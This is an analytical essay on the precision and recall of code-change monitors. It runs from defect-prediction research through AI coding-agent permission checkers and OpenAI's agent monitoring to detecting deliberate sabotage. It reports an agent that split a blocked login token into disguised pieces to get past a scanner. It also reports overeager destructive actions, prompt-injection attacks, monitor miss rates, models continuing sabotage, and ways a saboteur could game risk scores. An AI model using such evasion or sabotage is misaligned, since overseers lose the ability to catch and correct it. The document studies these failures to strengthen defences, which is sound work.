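Suppose a monitor with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% checks 100,000 changes. If 15% of the changes are defective, it flags 13,500 of the 15,000 defective ones and 850 of the 85,000 sound ones, so about 94% of its alarms are correct. If the monitor is instead used to detect sabotage, and 10 of the 100,000 changes are sabotaged, it flags 9 of those and about 1,000 of the other 99,990. Less than 1% of its 1,009 or so alarms are then correct.

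| Bad changes in 100,000 | Caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 13,500 | 850 | 94% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 950 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

Recall and the false-positive rate are the same in every row. The calculation is easiest in odds. If $b$ is the base rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, the odds that an alarm is right are

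$$\frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{r}{f}$$

The monitor determines only the second factor, which is 90 here. With 10 sabotaged changes, the odds that a change is sabotaged are 1 to 9,999 before any alarm, and multiplying by 90 raises them to about 1 to 111.

For half the alarms to be right at that base rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. Confirming that a monitor is this good would take more than 33,000 sound changes without a single false alarm, because a monitor that raises no false alarms on $n$ sound changes could still plausibly have a true false-positive rate as high as $3/n$.

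A monitor with a precision of 0.9% can still be useful. The team reads 1% of the changes and finds 90% of the sabotage. At 20 minutes per alarm, the team reads for 37 hours for each sabotaged change it finds, which a bank might consider worthwhile.

### Defects found per line read

Measuring review effort by the number of alarms treats a two-line change and a two-thousand-line change as equal work. Effort-aware evaluation instead counts the defects a team finds for a given amount of reading, usually measured in lines. The limit is usually 20% of the modified lines, as in the 2013 study by Kamei and colleagues, but that figure is a convention with no special justification.

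When a team can review only a fixed number of lines, the order of review should depend on each change's size as well as its risk. Suppose the team has time for 100 lines. One change has 400 lines and a 60% chance of being defective, and four others have 25 lines and a 20% chance each. If the team sorts by risk, it starts with the large change and runs out of time a quarter of the way through. The four small changes fit the budget and include 0.8 defective changes on average. An effort-aware predictor therefore sorts by the chance of a defect divided by the number of lines, which is 0.008 for each small change and 0.0015 for the large one.

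To compare whole rankings, researchers plot the share of defects found against the share of lines read. A common summary is

$$P_{opt} = 1 - \frac{A_{best} - A_{model}}{A_{best} - A_{worst}}$$

where each $A$ is the area under a curve. The best possible order scores 1, the worst scores 0, and a random order scores about 0.5.

### A ranking that needs no training

In *Effort-aware just-in-time defect prediction* (2016), Yang and colleagues reported that many simple rankings that needed no training beat the best trained models on this kind of test. Each ranking sorted changes by one measurement, such as the length of the files before the change, with the smallest values first. The rankings needed no labels, so a team could use them from the first day of a project. The result suggested that researchers had spent decades making defect prediction more complicated than necessary.

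Fu and Menzies (2017), in *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction*, reran the experiment on the same six open-source projects. They reproduced the original numbers almost exactly but interpreted them differently, because the 2016 study had pooled the projects. On any one project, about half of the 12 rankings found significantly fewer defective changes than the best trained model. Between two and six found significantly more, but a team without labels couldn't tell which ones those were.

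Fu and Menzies therefore built OneWay, which tries all 12 rankings on a project's past labeled changes and keeps the best one. It found 42% of the defective changes on average, compared with 32% for Kamei and colleagues' effort-aware regression. But ranking by file length alone found 43%. A team that had picked file length from the start would have done at least as well on these projects, although identifying it as the ranking to use required labels.

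A year later, Huang, Xia and Lo (2018), in *Revisiting supervised and unsupervised models for effort-aware just-in-time defect prediction*, explained the source of the advantage. Most changes are tiny, but a few are very large. One change to the email program Columba modified about 87,000 lines, 13% of all the modified lines in that project's data. A ranking that favors small files also tends to favor small changes, and many of those fit into 20% of the lines.

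Huang and colleagues also proposed a trained method called CBS+. It uses logistic regression to divide the changes into probably defective and probably clean, sorts each group by risk per line, and puts the probably defective group first. The table gives averages over the six projects, with each method tested on changes made after the ones it was trained on.

| Method | Changes read | Defective changes found | Precision | False alarms before the first defect |
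|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort-aware regression | 33% | 31% | 20% | 1 |
| Shortest files first, no training | 60% | 43% | 16% | 53 |
| OneWay | 52% | 42% | 19% | 65 |
| CBS+ | 33% | 47% | 28% | 1 |

The first two columns show that the untrained ranking selected 60% of the changes but found only 43% of the defective ones, while a random 60% would include about 60% of them. The changes it selected were less likely than average to be defective, and it came out ahead under a budget in lines only because they were short. The regression also did no better than random selection. Only CBS+ found clearly more defective changes than random selection of the same number would.

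Whether this matters depends on what reading costs. If the work is proportional to the number of lines, the untrained ranking really does find more defects than the regression for the same effort. But a reviewer who opens a change has to work out what it is for, and that takes time even if the change is one line long. The first 53 changes would also contain no defects. Huang and colleagues cite a survey on tools for locating faults in which most practitioners found it unacceptable if the first 10 suggestions were all wrong. (They had overstated these initial false alarms in a 2017 version of the study, because their program counted up to the second defect. The figures here are the corrected ones.)

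Which method ranks best can also depend on the measure. CBS+ did best within the first 20% of the lines, but the untrained ranking and OneWay had higher values of $P_{opt}$, which covers the whole curve. CBS+ puts large risky changes ahead of small ones that it classifies as clean, so its progress slows in the middle, which doesn't matter to a team that will never read that far.

Yan, Fang and colleagues (2017) compared trained and untrained rankings of whole files in *File-level defect prediction*. Untrained rankings did not significantly beat the best trained model within a project, but could beat it across projects, where trained models are weaker. Bludau and Pretschner raise a more basic objection in *Rethinking Effort Awareness*, arguing that effort-aware tests overstate performance because they ignore time. The experiments above rank two months of changes together, whereas a team has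 to decide about Monday's changes before it has seen Friday's.

### Putting a price on a missed defect

Herbold found that treating everything as defective beat most cross-project methods on cost, a result closely related to this dispute. The "flag everything" rule gives all files the same score, and Herbold broke ties by putting the smallest files first, so with a limited budget the rule becomes another untrained, smallest-first ranking. The first 20% of the code in that order contained 34% of the defects in one collection and 32% in the other, and none of the 26 methods ranked above the rule.

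Another of Herbold's measures assumes that a team reviews exactly the files the predictor flags, and it treats one missed defect as being as bad as 15 needless reviews. Only one method ranked above flagging every file. But about a third of the files in the larger collection were defective, so reviewing all of them would have wasted relatively little time.

Herbold also ranked the methods by AUC and similar measures that ignore cost. This ranking had almost no correlation with the ranking by cost (−0.047). Only 6 of the 26 methods were originally published with any evaluation of cost.

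When bad changes are rare, the monitor is the best choice over a much wider range of possible damage. With 10 sabotaged changes in 100,000, the monitor from the start of this section requires 1,009 reviews to catch 9. That is better than reviewing nothing if catching one sabotaged change is worth more than about 112 reviews. Reviewing everything takes another 98,991 reviews to catch the tenth, so it makes sense only if catching one is worth more than about 99,000 reviews. Both figures assume that a reviewer always recognizes sabotage. Because the range is so wide, a team can choose sensibly without a precise estimate of the damage.

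### Auto mode

Coding agents normally ask the user before they run a risky command. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of these requests, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026). Auto mode lets a language model decide instead. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so it is an action-only monitor. Many harmless actions, such as reading a file, run without this check.

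The checker works in two stages. First, a quick filter gives a yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding.

| | Real actions wrongly blocked (10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
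| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action, such as deleting shared branches after a vague request to tidy up, goes beyond what the user authorized. The second stage reduces false blocks from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 actions, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first-stage filter had caught. If 1 in 10,000 actions were dangerous, about 1 in 900 alarms would be correct with the filter alone, and about 1 in 50 with the full system.

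That would be a very poor ratio for a human reviewer, but auto mode sends most of its alarms back to the agent. The agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the task. The system stops and asks a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 harmless actions to get 20 false blocks.

The 17% is about 9 misses in 52 cases. For a sample this small, a standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is

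$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 9/52$, $n = 52$ and $z = 1.96$, it runs from 9% to 30%. So 52 cases are enough to establish that auto mode misses a substantial share of such actions, but not whether it misses one in eleven or nearly one in three. Narrowing the range to about three percentage points either way would take some 600 cases. (The filter's 6.6% isn't a whole number of cases out of 52, so Anthropic probably averaged several runs. Repeating the runs doesn't add new cases.)

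The interval covers only random sampling error. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone flagged it afterward, so overeager actions that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic also used the same cases to tune the quick filter and to decide what the checker should see, which probably makes the results somewhat too favorable.

The synthetic test gives a much tighter interval, from 4% to 7%, but for a different kind of action, sending secrets to an outside server, which rarely raises the question of whether the user agreed. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request, the checker took that as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

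In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported an experiment, designed mainly to test human approvers, in which auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 planted dangerous commands and missed 11%. This miss rate is within the March interval, and the commands were different, so the two results don't establish an improvement.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, provided better evidence of improvement by attacking auto mode with synthetic cases. After Anthropic strengthened the checker, it caught about half of the held-out attacks it had missed before, and missed about 2% of those it had caught before. Its miss rate over all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

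### Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs most commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network. When an action would go outside the sandbox, a second agent, Auto-review, can decide in place of the user whether to allow it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

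These numbers measure convenience, and a reviewer that approved all 720 requests would score even better. In a separate sample of requests that users had approved, Auto-review also approved 99.1%. If it was wrong to deny the other 0.9%, it would deny six or seven of every 720 harmless requests, about as many as it denied in the snapshot. So the snapshot would look much the same if none of the 720 requests had been dangerous.

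Because real traffic contains few dangerous requests, Trębacz and colleagues measured recall on synthetic ones. Auto-review denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The 99.3% figure covers only remote code execution, theft of secrets and uploads to outside servers. It falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the additional misses not serious enough to deny.

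Auto-review's recall was 96.1% on the hard version of a benchmark named MonitoringBench, but a whole run counted as caught if Auto-review rejected any action in it. False alarms also add up over a run. If errors are independent, a false-positive rate of 0.9% per request gives a harmless run with 50 requests about a 36% chance of at least one denial. A calculation therefore shouldn't combine recall per run with a false-positive rate per action.

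A later test found more successful attacks than the 99.3% might suggest. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios 10 times each. The attacks succeeded in 19% of runs when Codex had full access and in 5.8% with Auto-review, so the reviewer stopped roughly 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models using auto mode, but only about 0.1% succeeded against those models without it, so the test provides little evidence about auto mode's own recall. The test was also funded by a competitor of OpenAI, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

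### Permissions that nobody wrote down

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report much higher miss rates in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They tested both products and Qwen Code in November, giving the agents 128 routine requests, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files. Each request came with a hidden list of the things the agent was allowed to touch.

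| Product | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The checkers did not block forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones. The main reason is that 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old test files without saying that colleagues' files are off limits. When Yang and colleagues added the rules to the requests and resubmitted the same actions, the miss rates fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and 20% to 26% for Codex. The checkers then wrongly blocked only 2% or 3% of the permitted actions.

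Using a stronger model as the checker did not help when the rules were not written down. Codex's usual model missed 77 of the 84 forbidden actions in a repeat test, and a more powerful one missed 82. Trębacz and colleagues had found that stronger models judged risk and intent better, but even a stronger model cannot recover a rule that nobody has stated. Writing the rules down also improved the agents, which proposed no forbidden actions in 384 new runs.

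The samples are small, and the checkers are inconsistent. Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 forbidden actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

A monitor's false-positive rate depends on which good items it sees. The same checker had a false-positive rate of 0.4% in Anthropic's test but wrongly blocked 37% of permitted actions in this one. Anthropic's 10,000 actions came from ordinary work, most of it presumably routine, whereas nearly every action in this test deleted, stopped or restarted something. The calculation at the start of this section held the rate fixed for simplicity, but a team should measure it on its own traffic.

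### A thousand alerts in tens of millions of runs

OpenAI also monitors the coding agents that its own staff use, reviewing their actions afterward. In March 2026, the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand reported results from the first five months, which covered tens of millions of runs. Moderate-severity alerts were set off by about 1,000 conversations, many of which were deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. No real conversation reached the highest level, which is meant for cases such as coherent scheming.

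Even if every moderate alert had been false and there were only 20 million runs, the false-positive rate at that level would be 0.005%. That is below the 0.009% needed in the sabotage example, so alarms this rare are achievable in practice. But a monitor can also raise few alarms because it misses real problems, and we can't tell from the count alone what this one missed.

OpenAI's main evidence on that point is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. Employees are more likely to notice conspicuous bad runs, which are also the easiest for a monitor to catch, so their reports are not a random sample for estimating recall. Suppose there were 200 bad runs, and employees reported the 20 most obvious. A monitor that caught those 20 and 60 of the others would have flagged every reported run, but its recall would be only 40%. Flagging all of 5 reported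 runs is also much weaker evidence than flagging all of 500.

Reading a random sample of unflagged runs would avoid this bias, but it doesn't work well for very rare events. In the sabotage example, one bad change remains among about 99,000 unflagged ones, so a reviewer who read 1,000 of them would have a 1% chance of finding it. Developers therefore have to plant bad runs and count how many the monitor catches, which measures recall only on the kinds of misbehavior they thought to plant.

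OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes behavior that the company's tests had not covered. After a scanner blocked an agent from using a login token, the agent split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together when the program ran. Each step could pass as harmless, so OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and all those they missed were low severity. OpenAI did not publish the counts.

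OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a monitoring system with several stages. Small classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to increasingly thorough automated investigators. A run can contain a million tokens, so even a false-positive rate of one in a million per token would produce about one false flag per run. The later stages have to remove nearly all of these. If a likely violation of a critical security boundary remains, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, but it has not given the system's recall or false-positive rate.

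## What happened when developers were given the warnings

A warning prevents a defect only if somebody acts on it. Researchers have mostly tested defect predictors on old data, where nobody has to act on the results, so there is much less evidence about how developers respond.

### Google's list of bug-prone files

In the best-known trial, Lewis, Lin and colleagues deployed a predictor across Google and found "no identifiable change in developer behavior" (*Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?*, 2013).

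Lewis and colleagues first showed volunteer developers the output of two existing algorithms, according to a review of the study by Peters (2013). One was FixCache, which keeps a running list of files it predicts to be bug-prone. They tried one version that favored newer files and another that favored older ones. The other was the Rahman algorithm, which just ranks files by how many closed bugs they have had.

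Conversations with developers produced three requirements for the warnings. Developers should be able to act on a warning. The reason for it should be obvious, because developers otherwise suspect a false alarm. Warnings should also favor files that are causing trouble now over files that caused trouble years ago.

Lewis and colleagues then built a new version of the Rahman ranking, in which recent fixes count for more. A file's score is

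$$\sum_i \frac{1}{1 + e^{12 - 12t_i}}$$

where $t_i$ is the time of the file's $i$-th bug fix, on a scale from 0 (the start of the project) to 1 (now). A fix made today adds 0.5 to the score, and one made halfway through the project's life adds only 0.002. This favors current problems, and the reason for a warning is easy to explain: people have fixed this file a lot lately.

The warnings gave developers nothing specific to do. Repairing a flagged file raised its score, because the repair counted as another recent fix. Developers' behavior did not change significantly after the launch, which Lewis and colleagues blamed on the lack of actionable messages. That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by deploying a version with actionable messages. A before-and-after comparison can also miss a small effect.

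Google later turned the system off. *Issues with Google's Bug Prediction Algorithm* (Boyter, 2015) quotes an explanation from the person who wrote Google's original announcement. Whether or not developers already knew that a file was a trouble spot, the warning gave them no way to improve it. These warnings might also have made developers miss more useful ones. A few teams did like the reports on their own code, which helped them decide what to restructure.

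The ranking had agreed fairly well with developers' own judgments of which files were bad. The engineer therefore suggested automated uses, such as running the tests most likely to fail first. *Tricorder* (2015) lists fault prediction among several kinds of code analysis that had largely fallen out of use at Google because of workflow problems.

### Asking developers which changes are risky

*An Industrial Study on the Risk of Software Changes* (Shihab, Hassan and colleagues, 2012) describes a more encouraging experience with Research in Motion, the maker of BlackBerry phones. For a year, developers there could use an optional menu to mark each change as risky or not. "Risky" meant that the change needed careful review or more testing. More than 450 developers in over 60 teams labeled more than 7,000 changes.

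Shihab and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to these labels, using 23 measurements of each change and its files. One model for the whole company found 59% of the risky changes, with a precision 1.32 times that of random flagging. Adding the developer's name raised these figures to 77.5% and 1.72, because developers judged risk differently. Teams that worked on applications rarely marked small changes as risky, while the user interface team marked any change that might affect other parts of the code.

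Teams at the company began using a prototype that classified the changes developers had left unlabeled, nearly 60% of the total. People looked more closely at changes where the prototype's classification differed from the developer's. A development manager liked that each model used only a few factors, so managers could see why it had flagged a change. He also wanted it to suggest a remedy, for example by estimating how much a review or extra tests would reduce the risk. Google's tool had not suggested remedies either.

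This shows that a company found the predictions worth using, but the prototype was new, and Shihab and colleagues did not measure whether it prevented any bugs. The models were also trained on the developers' labels, so they may have learned to miss the same bad changes that the developers missed. Of the changes that developers marked as safe, 3.1% introduced a bug. Of those, 71% were connected to other changes, for instance because they relied on recently modified functions, compared with 7% of the changes that really were safe.

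### Holding changes back at Meta

Meta used predictions of risk to decide which code changes to hold back. The company used to freeze much of its code during busy periods such as holidays, and asked experts to list the parts where changes seemed most dangerous. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) checked this method against past changes. The experts' list would have held back 27% of changes and caught 38% of those that caused outages. With the same number of changes held back, a model that scored files would have caught 56%, and one that scored individual changes 61%.

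Meta gave the file model its first major test over three days of record traffic in July 2023, and there were no outages. The model held back 26% of changes. Developers released about a third of these by giving an accepted reason, and most of the rest waited until the three days were over.

That winter, the company switched to the model that scores changes, and it held back 16% of them. Compared with the previous winter's freeze, developers merged 42% more changes and there were 52% fewer outages, so outages per change fell by about two thirds. The comparison has no control group, so anything else that made Meta's systems more reliable that year would also make the model look better. Use of the score has since spread. Meta (2025) reports 19 uses, and says that during one event in 2024 developers merged more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would previously have stopped.

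Most of the changes such a gate holds back are harmless. In the test data for *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, only 305 of about 181,000 changes caused severe faults. At the narrowest gate, the logistic regression held back about 9,000 changes and caught 57 of those 305, so only about 1 in 160 of the changes it stopped would have caused a severe fault. Developers would soon ignore a code reviewer who was wrong that often. A gate can still work because it stops the change whether or not the author believes the warning, and a false alarm usually delays a change by only a few days.

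Meta also shows developers the reasons for a high score and possible ways to lower it. This caused a problem for Mockus and colleagues, whose model gave higher scores to changes with more reviewers and to files with better test coverage, probably because engineers take more care over code they know to be dangerous. A developer who read the model as advice would have removed reviewers and tests. Many of the measurements overlapped, so the team could choose ones that implied sensible actions without losing much accuracy.

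### Advice with something to do

A randomized trial provides better evidence about the effects of advice. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5% at Meta. About half went through the usual review. For the others, the system assigned an additional reviewer who had recently worked with the author or on the files. A dialog box appeared if the author tried to merge the change without dealing with the warning.

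Authors could clear the warning by getting the reviewer's approval or adding a way to switch the change off quickly. They could bypass it by giving a reason. The number of changes whose final version scored below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.6%, and authors abandoned 13% more changes. Reviewers wrote 6% more comments, while the time from submission to completion rose by only 0.45%.

Warnings can change what developers do, at least when they come with a specific next step, but the trial did not establish that the extra attention prevented faults. If high-risk changes cause severe faults about as often as in the 2024 data, each group would have had only about 70 high-risk changes that caused one, too few to detect even a 20% reduction reliably. A lower score is also weaker evidence than a prevented fault, because a developer might lower the score without making the change safer.

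Yu, McIntosh and colleagues (2024) compared reviewers with and without a risk assessment tool. Those with the tool tended to find known defects faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. Yu and colleagues still concluded that the tool had a positive effect on review practices.

### Approving changes automatically

Meta has since gone further and lets low-risk changes skip human review. Its system, RADAR, checks that a change is eligible and has a low enough risk score, then sends it to a language model for review. To approve the change, the model must classify every part of it as a safe type, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. By default, a human author's change must be among the safest 5% by risk score. Changes from automated sources with a good safety record can qualify if they are in the safest 50%.

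*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that RADAR had reviewed about 535,000 changes and merged about 332,000. The changes it reviewed caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other changes, and developers undid them a third as often.

These comparisons are weak evidence about whether removing the human reviewer was safe, because RADAR selects changes that were unlikely to cause trouble anyway. In the 2024 data, the half of changes that Meta's best model scored as safest already caused severe faults at about an eighth of the rate of the other half. Selecting simple kinds of changes from sources with clean records would lower the rate further. A fairer test would be to send a random sample of the changes RADAR approves to human reviewers and compare the results.

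Even with these limits, Meta's record suggests that using risk models automatically can work where general advice fails. Adams and colleagues describe this as a shift from using the models for information to using them for action. But advice also produced results in the randomized trial, so full automation doesn't seem necessary. Google's file warnings lacked any definite consequence or next step. The comparison is rough, because Google flagged whole files and Meta mostly scored changes, which give a reviewer much less code to search.

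### What Google learned from static analysis

Google had similar difficulties with static analysis, which looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it. Unlike a defect predictor, a static analysis tool usually points to a specific problem on a specific line. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes three failed attempts to get developers to use one such tool, FindBugs.

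In 2006, Google put the warnings on a dashboard, which few developers visited. A small team then filed bug reports for the most important ones, and in 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week on the backlog. They reviewed 3,954 warnings, filed reports for 44% of them, and fixed 16%. Many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix. Google next added the warnings to code review but stopped in 2011, partly because developers had lost confidence in the tool.

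Google did better when it moved some checks into the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Developers ignored compiler warnings, so the team made these checks produce errors instead, which stop the program from building. Before turning on a check, the team fixed every problem it flagged in Google's existing code. Timing also seems to have mattered. In a survey, developers considered 74% of the problems flagged during compilation to be real, compared with 21% of those found in code already in use.

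Google shows less certain warnings during code review, where it allows up to 10% "effective false positives". An effective false positive is a warning that the developer doesn't act on, even if it is correct. Reviewers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on a warning. If a check gets too many "Not useful" clicks, the team disables it until its author improves it. In early 2018, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times.

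One check flagged calls that passed unsupported codes to a text-formatting function. About once a week, a developer reported that the warning was wrong, although it was right every time. The complaints stopped when the team reworded the message to include the code that the function accepts.

Sadowski and colleagues conclude that a tool's success depends on how many bugs people fix, rather than how many it finds. This standard makes sense for ordinary bugs, where a warning that nobody understands is useless in practice.

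### When a comment is worth making

OpenAI adopted a similar standard for its automated code reviewer, a language model that can search a whole project and run its code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, weigh the expected benefit of each comment against its expected costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a comment is correct, $S$ the cost that a correct comment saves, $V$ the cost of checking the comment, and $F$ the further damage from a wrong one. The net value of the comment, which the reviewer should make as large as possible, is

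$$pS - V - (1 - p)F$$

The comment is worth making if this value is positive, which means that

$$p > \frac{V + F}{S + F}$$

Suppose checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment about a bug that would take two hours to deal with later is worth making if it has more than a 21% chance of being right, but one about a typo that would take five minutes is not worth making even if it is certain to be right.

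Trębacz and colleagues gave up some recall for higher precision because they expected people to bypass a reviewer that raised too many false alarms. When the reviewer had access only to the change, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. Access to the whole project improved both recall and precision.

The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent. Developers changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. The reviewer may be somewhat less accurate on the agent's code, but developers may also find it harder to judge comments on code they didn't write, or care less about fixing minor problems in it. Neither figure measures the reviewer's precision, because a developer can change code in response to a mistaken comment.

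A separate test measured recall on problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. Recall was consistently lower on model-written code than on human-written code, and it fell faster as the reviewer was given less computing time. The known problems in the model-written code may have been harder, however. Recall on all problems is probably lower than the test showed, because the test covers only problems that an earlier reviewer could find.

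OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code, so Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to get past its own checks. So far they consider the reviewer similarly effective on AI-written and human-written code. They also warn that teams could come to rely on it too much and treat a review with no comments as proof that the code is safe. This is more dangerous with a reviewer tuned to avoid false alarms, because it leaves out possible problems when its confidence is low.

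### How well people catch dangerous commands

People who approve an agent's actions can also become too trusting. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless.

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier behind auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

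| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. A person who approves commands after the classifier would therefore add less protection than the two separate rates suggest, at least for commands like these.

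The testers also became less careful. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

These figures may underestimate how careful people are with their own work. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, which contained none of their own code. Nothing they approved could do real damage, and some may have assumed this. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic was using the study to support making auto mode the default, so an independent replication would be valuable.

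Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to systems in use.

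### Why sabotage needs a different setting

The formula from Trębacz and colleagues gives a very different threshold for sabotage. Suppose catching a sabotaged change saves 100,000 minutes, or about ten months of one person's work. If checking and false alarms take up as many minutes as before, an alarm is worth raising when it has at least a 0.03% chance of being right. When sabotage is very rare, a monitor might be right in fewer than 1% of its alarms and still be well above this threshold, but it would be switched off under Google's 10% limit for code review.

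A team can't simply lower the threshold for everyone, because false alarms do more harm as people lose patience. If developers received a hundred false sabotage warnings for every real one, they would probably start to ignore comments about ordinary bugs too. It would be better to show developers only the comments that are likely to be right, and send weaker signs of sabotage to a small security team. Some responses could be automatic, such as delaying the change or having another model investigate. Meta's gates show that a company can accept very low precision when each false alarm does little harm.

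Developers' reactions are also a poor guide to whether a sabotage alarm is correct. Google's developers kept rejecting a correct warning about text formatting, even though nobody was trying to mislead them. A saboteur would deliberately make the code look sound, so a developer might well dismiss a correct alarm. If the team then disabled the checks that developers dismissed too often, it could remove the ones that catch the best-hidden sabotage.

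Explanations and bypasses also depend on the author being honest. Advice on how to lower a risk score helps a developer make a change safer, but a sabotaging agent could use it to avoid detection. Developers at Meta can release their own blocked changes by giving a reason, but an agent should not be able to.

Trębacz and colleagues similarly distinguish the reviewer that developers see from the automated checks that OpenAI uses to train its coding models. The training checks can be oversensitive because no developer has to read their false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues warn that using one verifier for both purposes could make it fail at both.

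A security team that reads rare alarms could lose concentration, as Anthropic's testers did within a single session. The team's manager could check for this by planting known bad changes among the alarms, without telling the reviewers which ones are planted, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

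## When the defect is deliberate

Size, complexity and churn help predict honest mistakes, but someone who plants a defect on purpose can avoid all three.

### How intent changes the evidence

Suppose 60% of accidentally defective changes are large, but only 20% of sound ones are. Learning that a change is large then triples the odds that it is defective. In general, a measurement $x$ multiplies the odds by

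$$\frac{P(x \mid \text{bad})}{P(x \mid \text{good})}$$

A team can estimate both probabilities from its old changes when defects are honest mistakes, but a saboteur controls the numerator, the probability that a bad change is large. If sabotaged changes are large as often as sound ones, the ratio is 1 and size doesn't help to detect them. If they are all small, size is misleading, because a predictor trained on accidental defects halves the odds of a defect for a small change (40% divided by 80%). On size alone, it would rank every sabotaged change as safer than average.

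Past frequencies are also a poorer guide to sabotage than to ordinary defects. If 5% of a team's changes were defective last year, the figure will probably be similar next year, because much the same people will be working on much the same code. A company that found no sabotage in 100,000 changes can infer a rate below 3 in 100,000 for next year only if it assumes that next year's changes will come from the same process. A new model could behave differently, and a model that sabotages only in certain situations might not have encountered one yet. Copies of one model also tend to behave alike, so many cases could occur at once.

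Detectors have hardly any natural examples of sabotage to train on. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no unprompted sabotage in any model it tested. When it placed models in research tasks where earlier actions had already begun to undermine the work, Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases. At Google DeepMind, Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) found that Gemini models misbehaved in 2% to 3% of simulated runs, often through overeagerness. Making the simulations more realistic and removing nudges to misbehave tended to bring sabotage close to zero. This is good news about the models, but it means detectors must learn mostly from planted examples and risk learning the style of whoever planted them.

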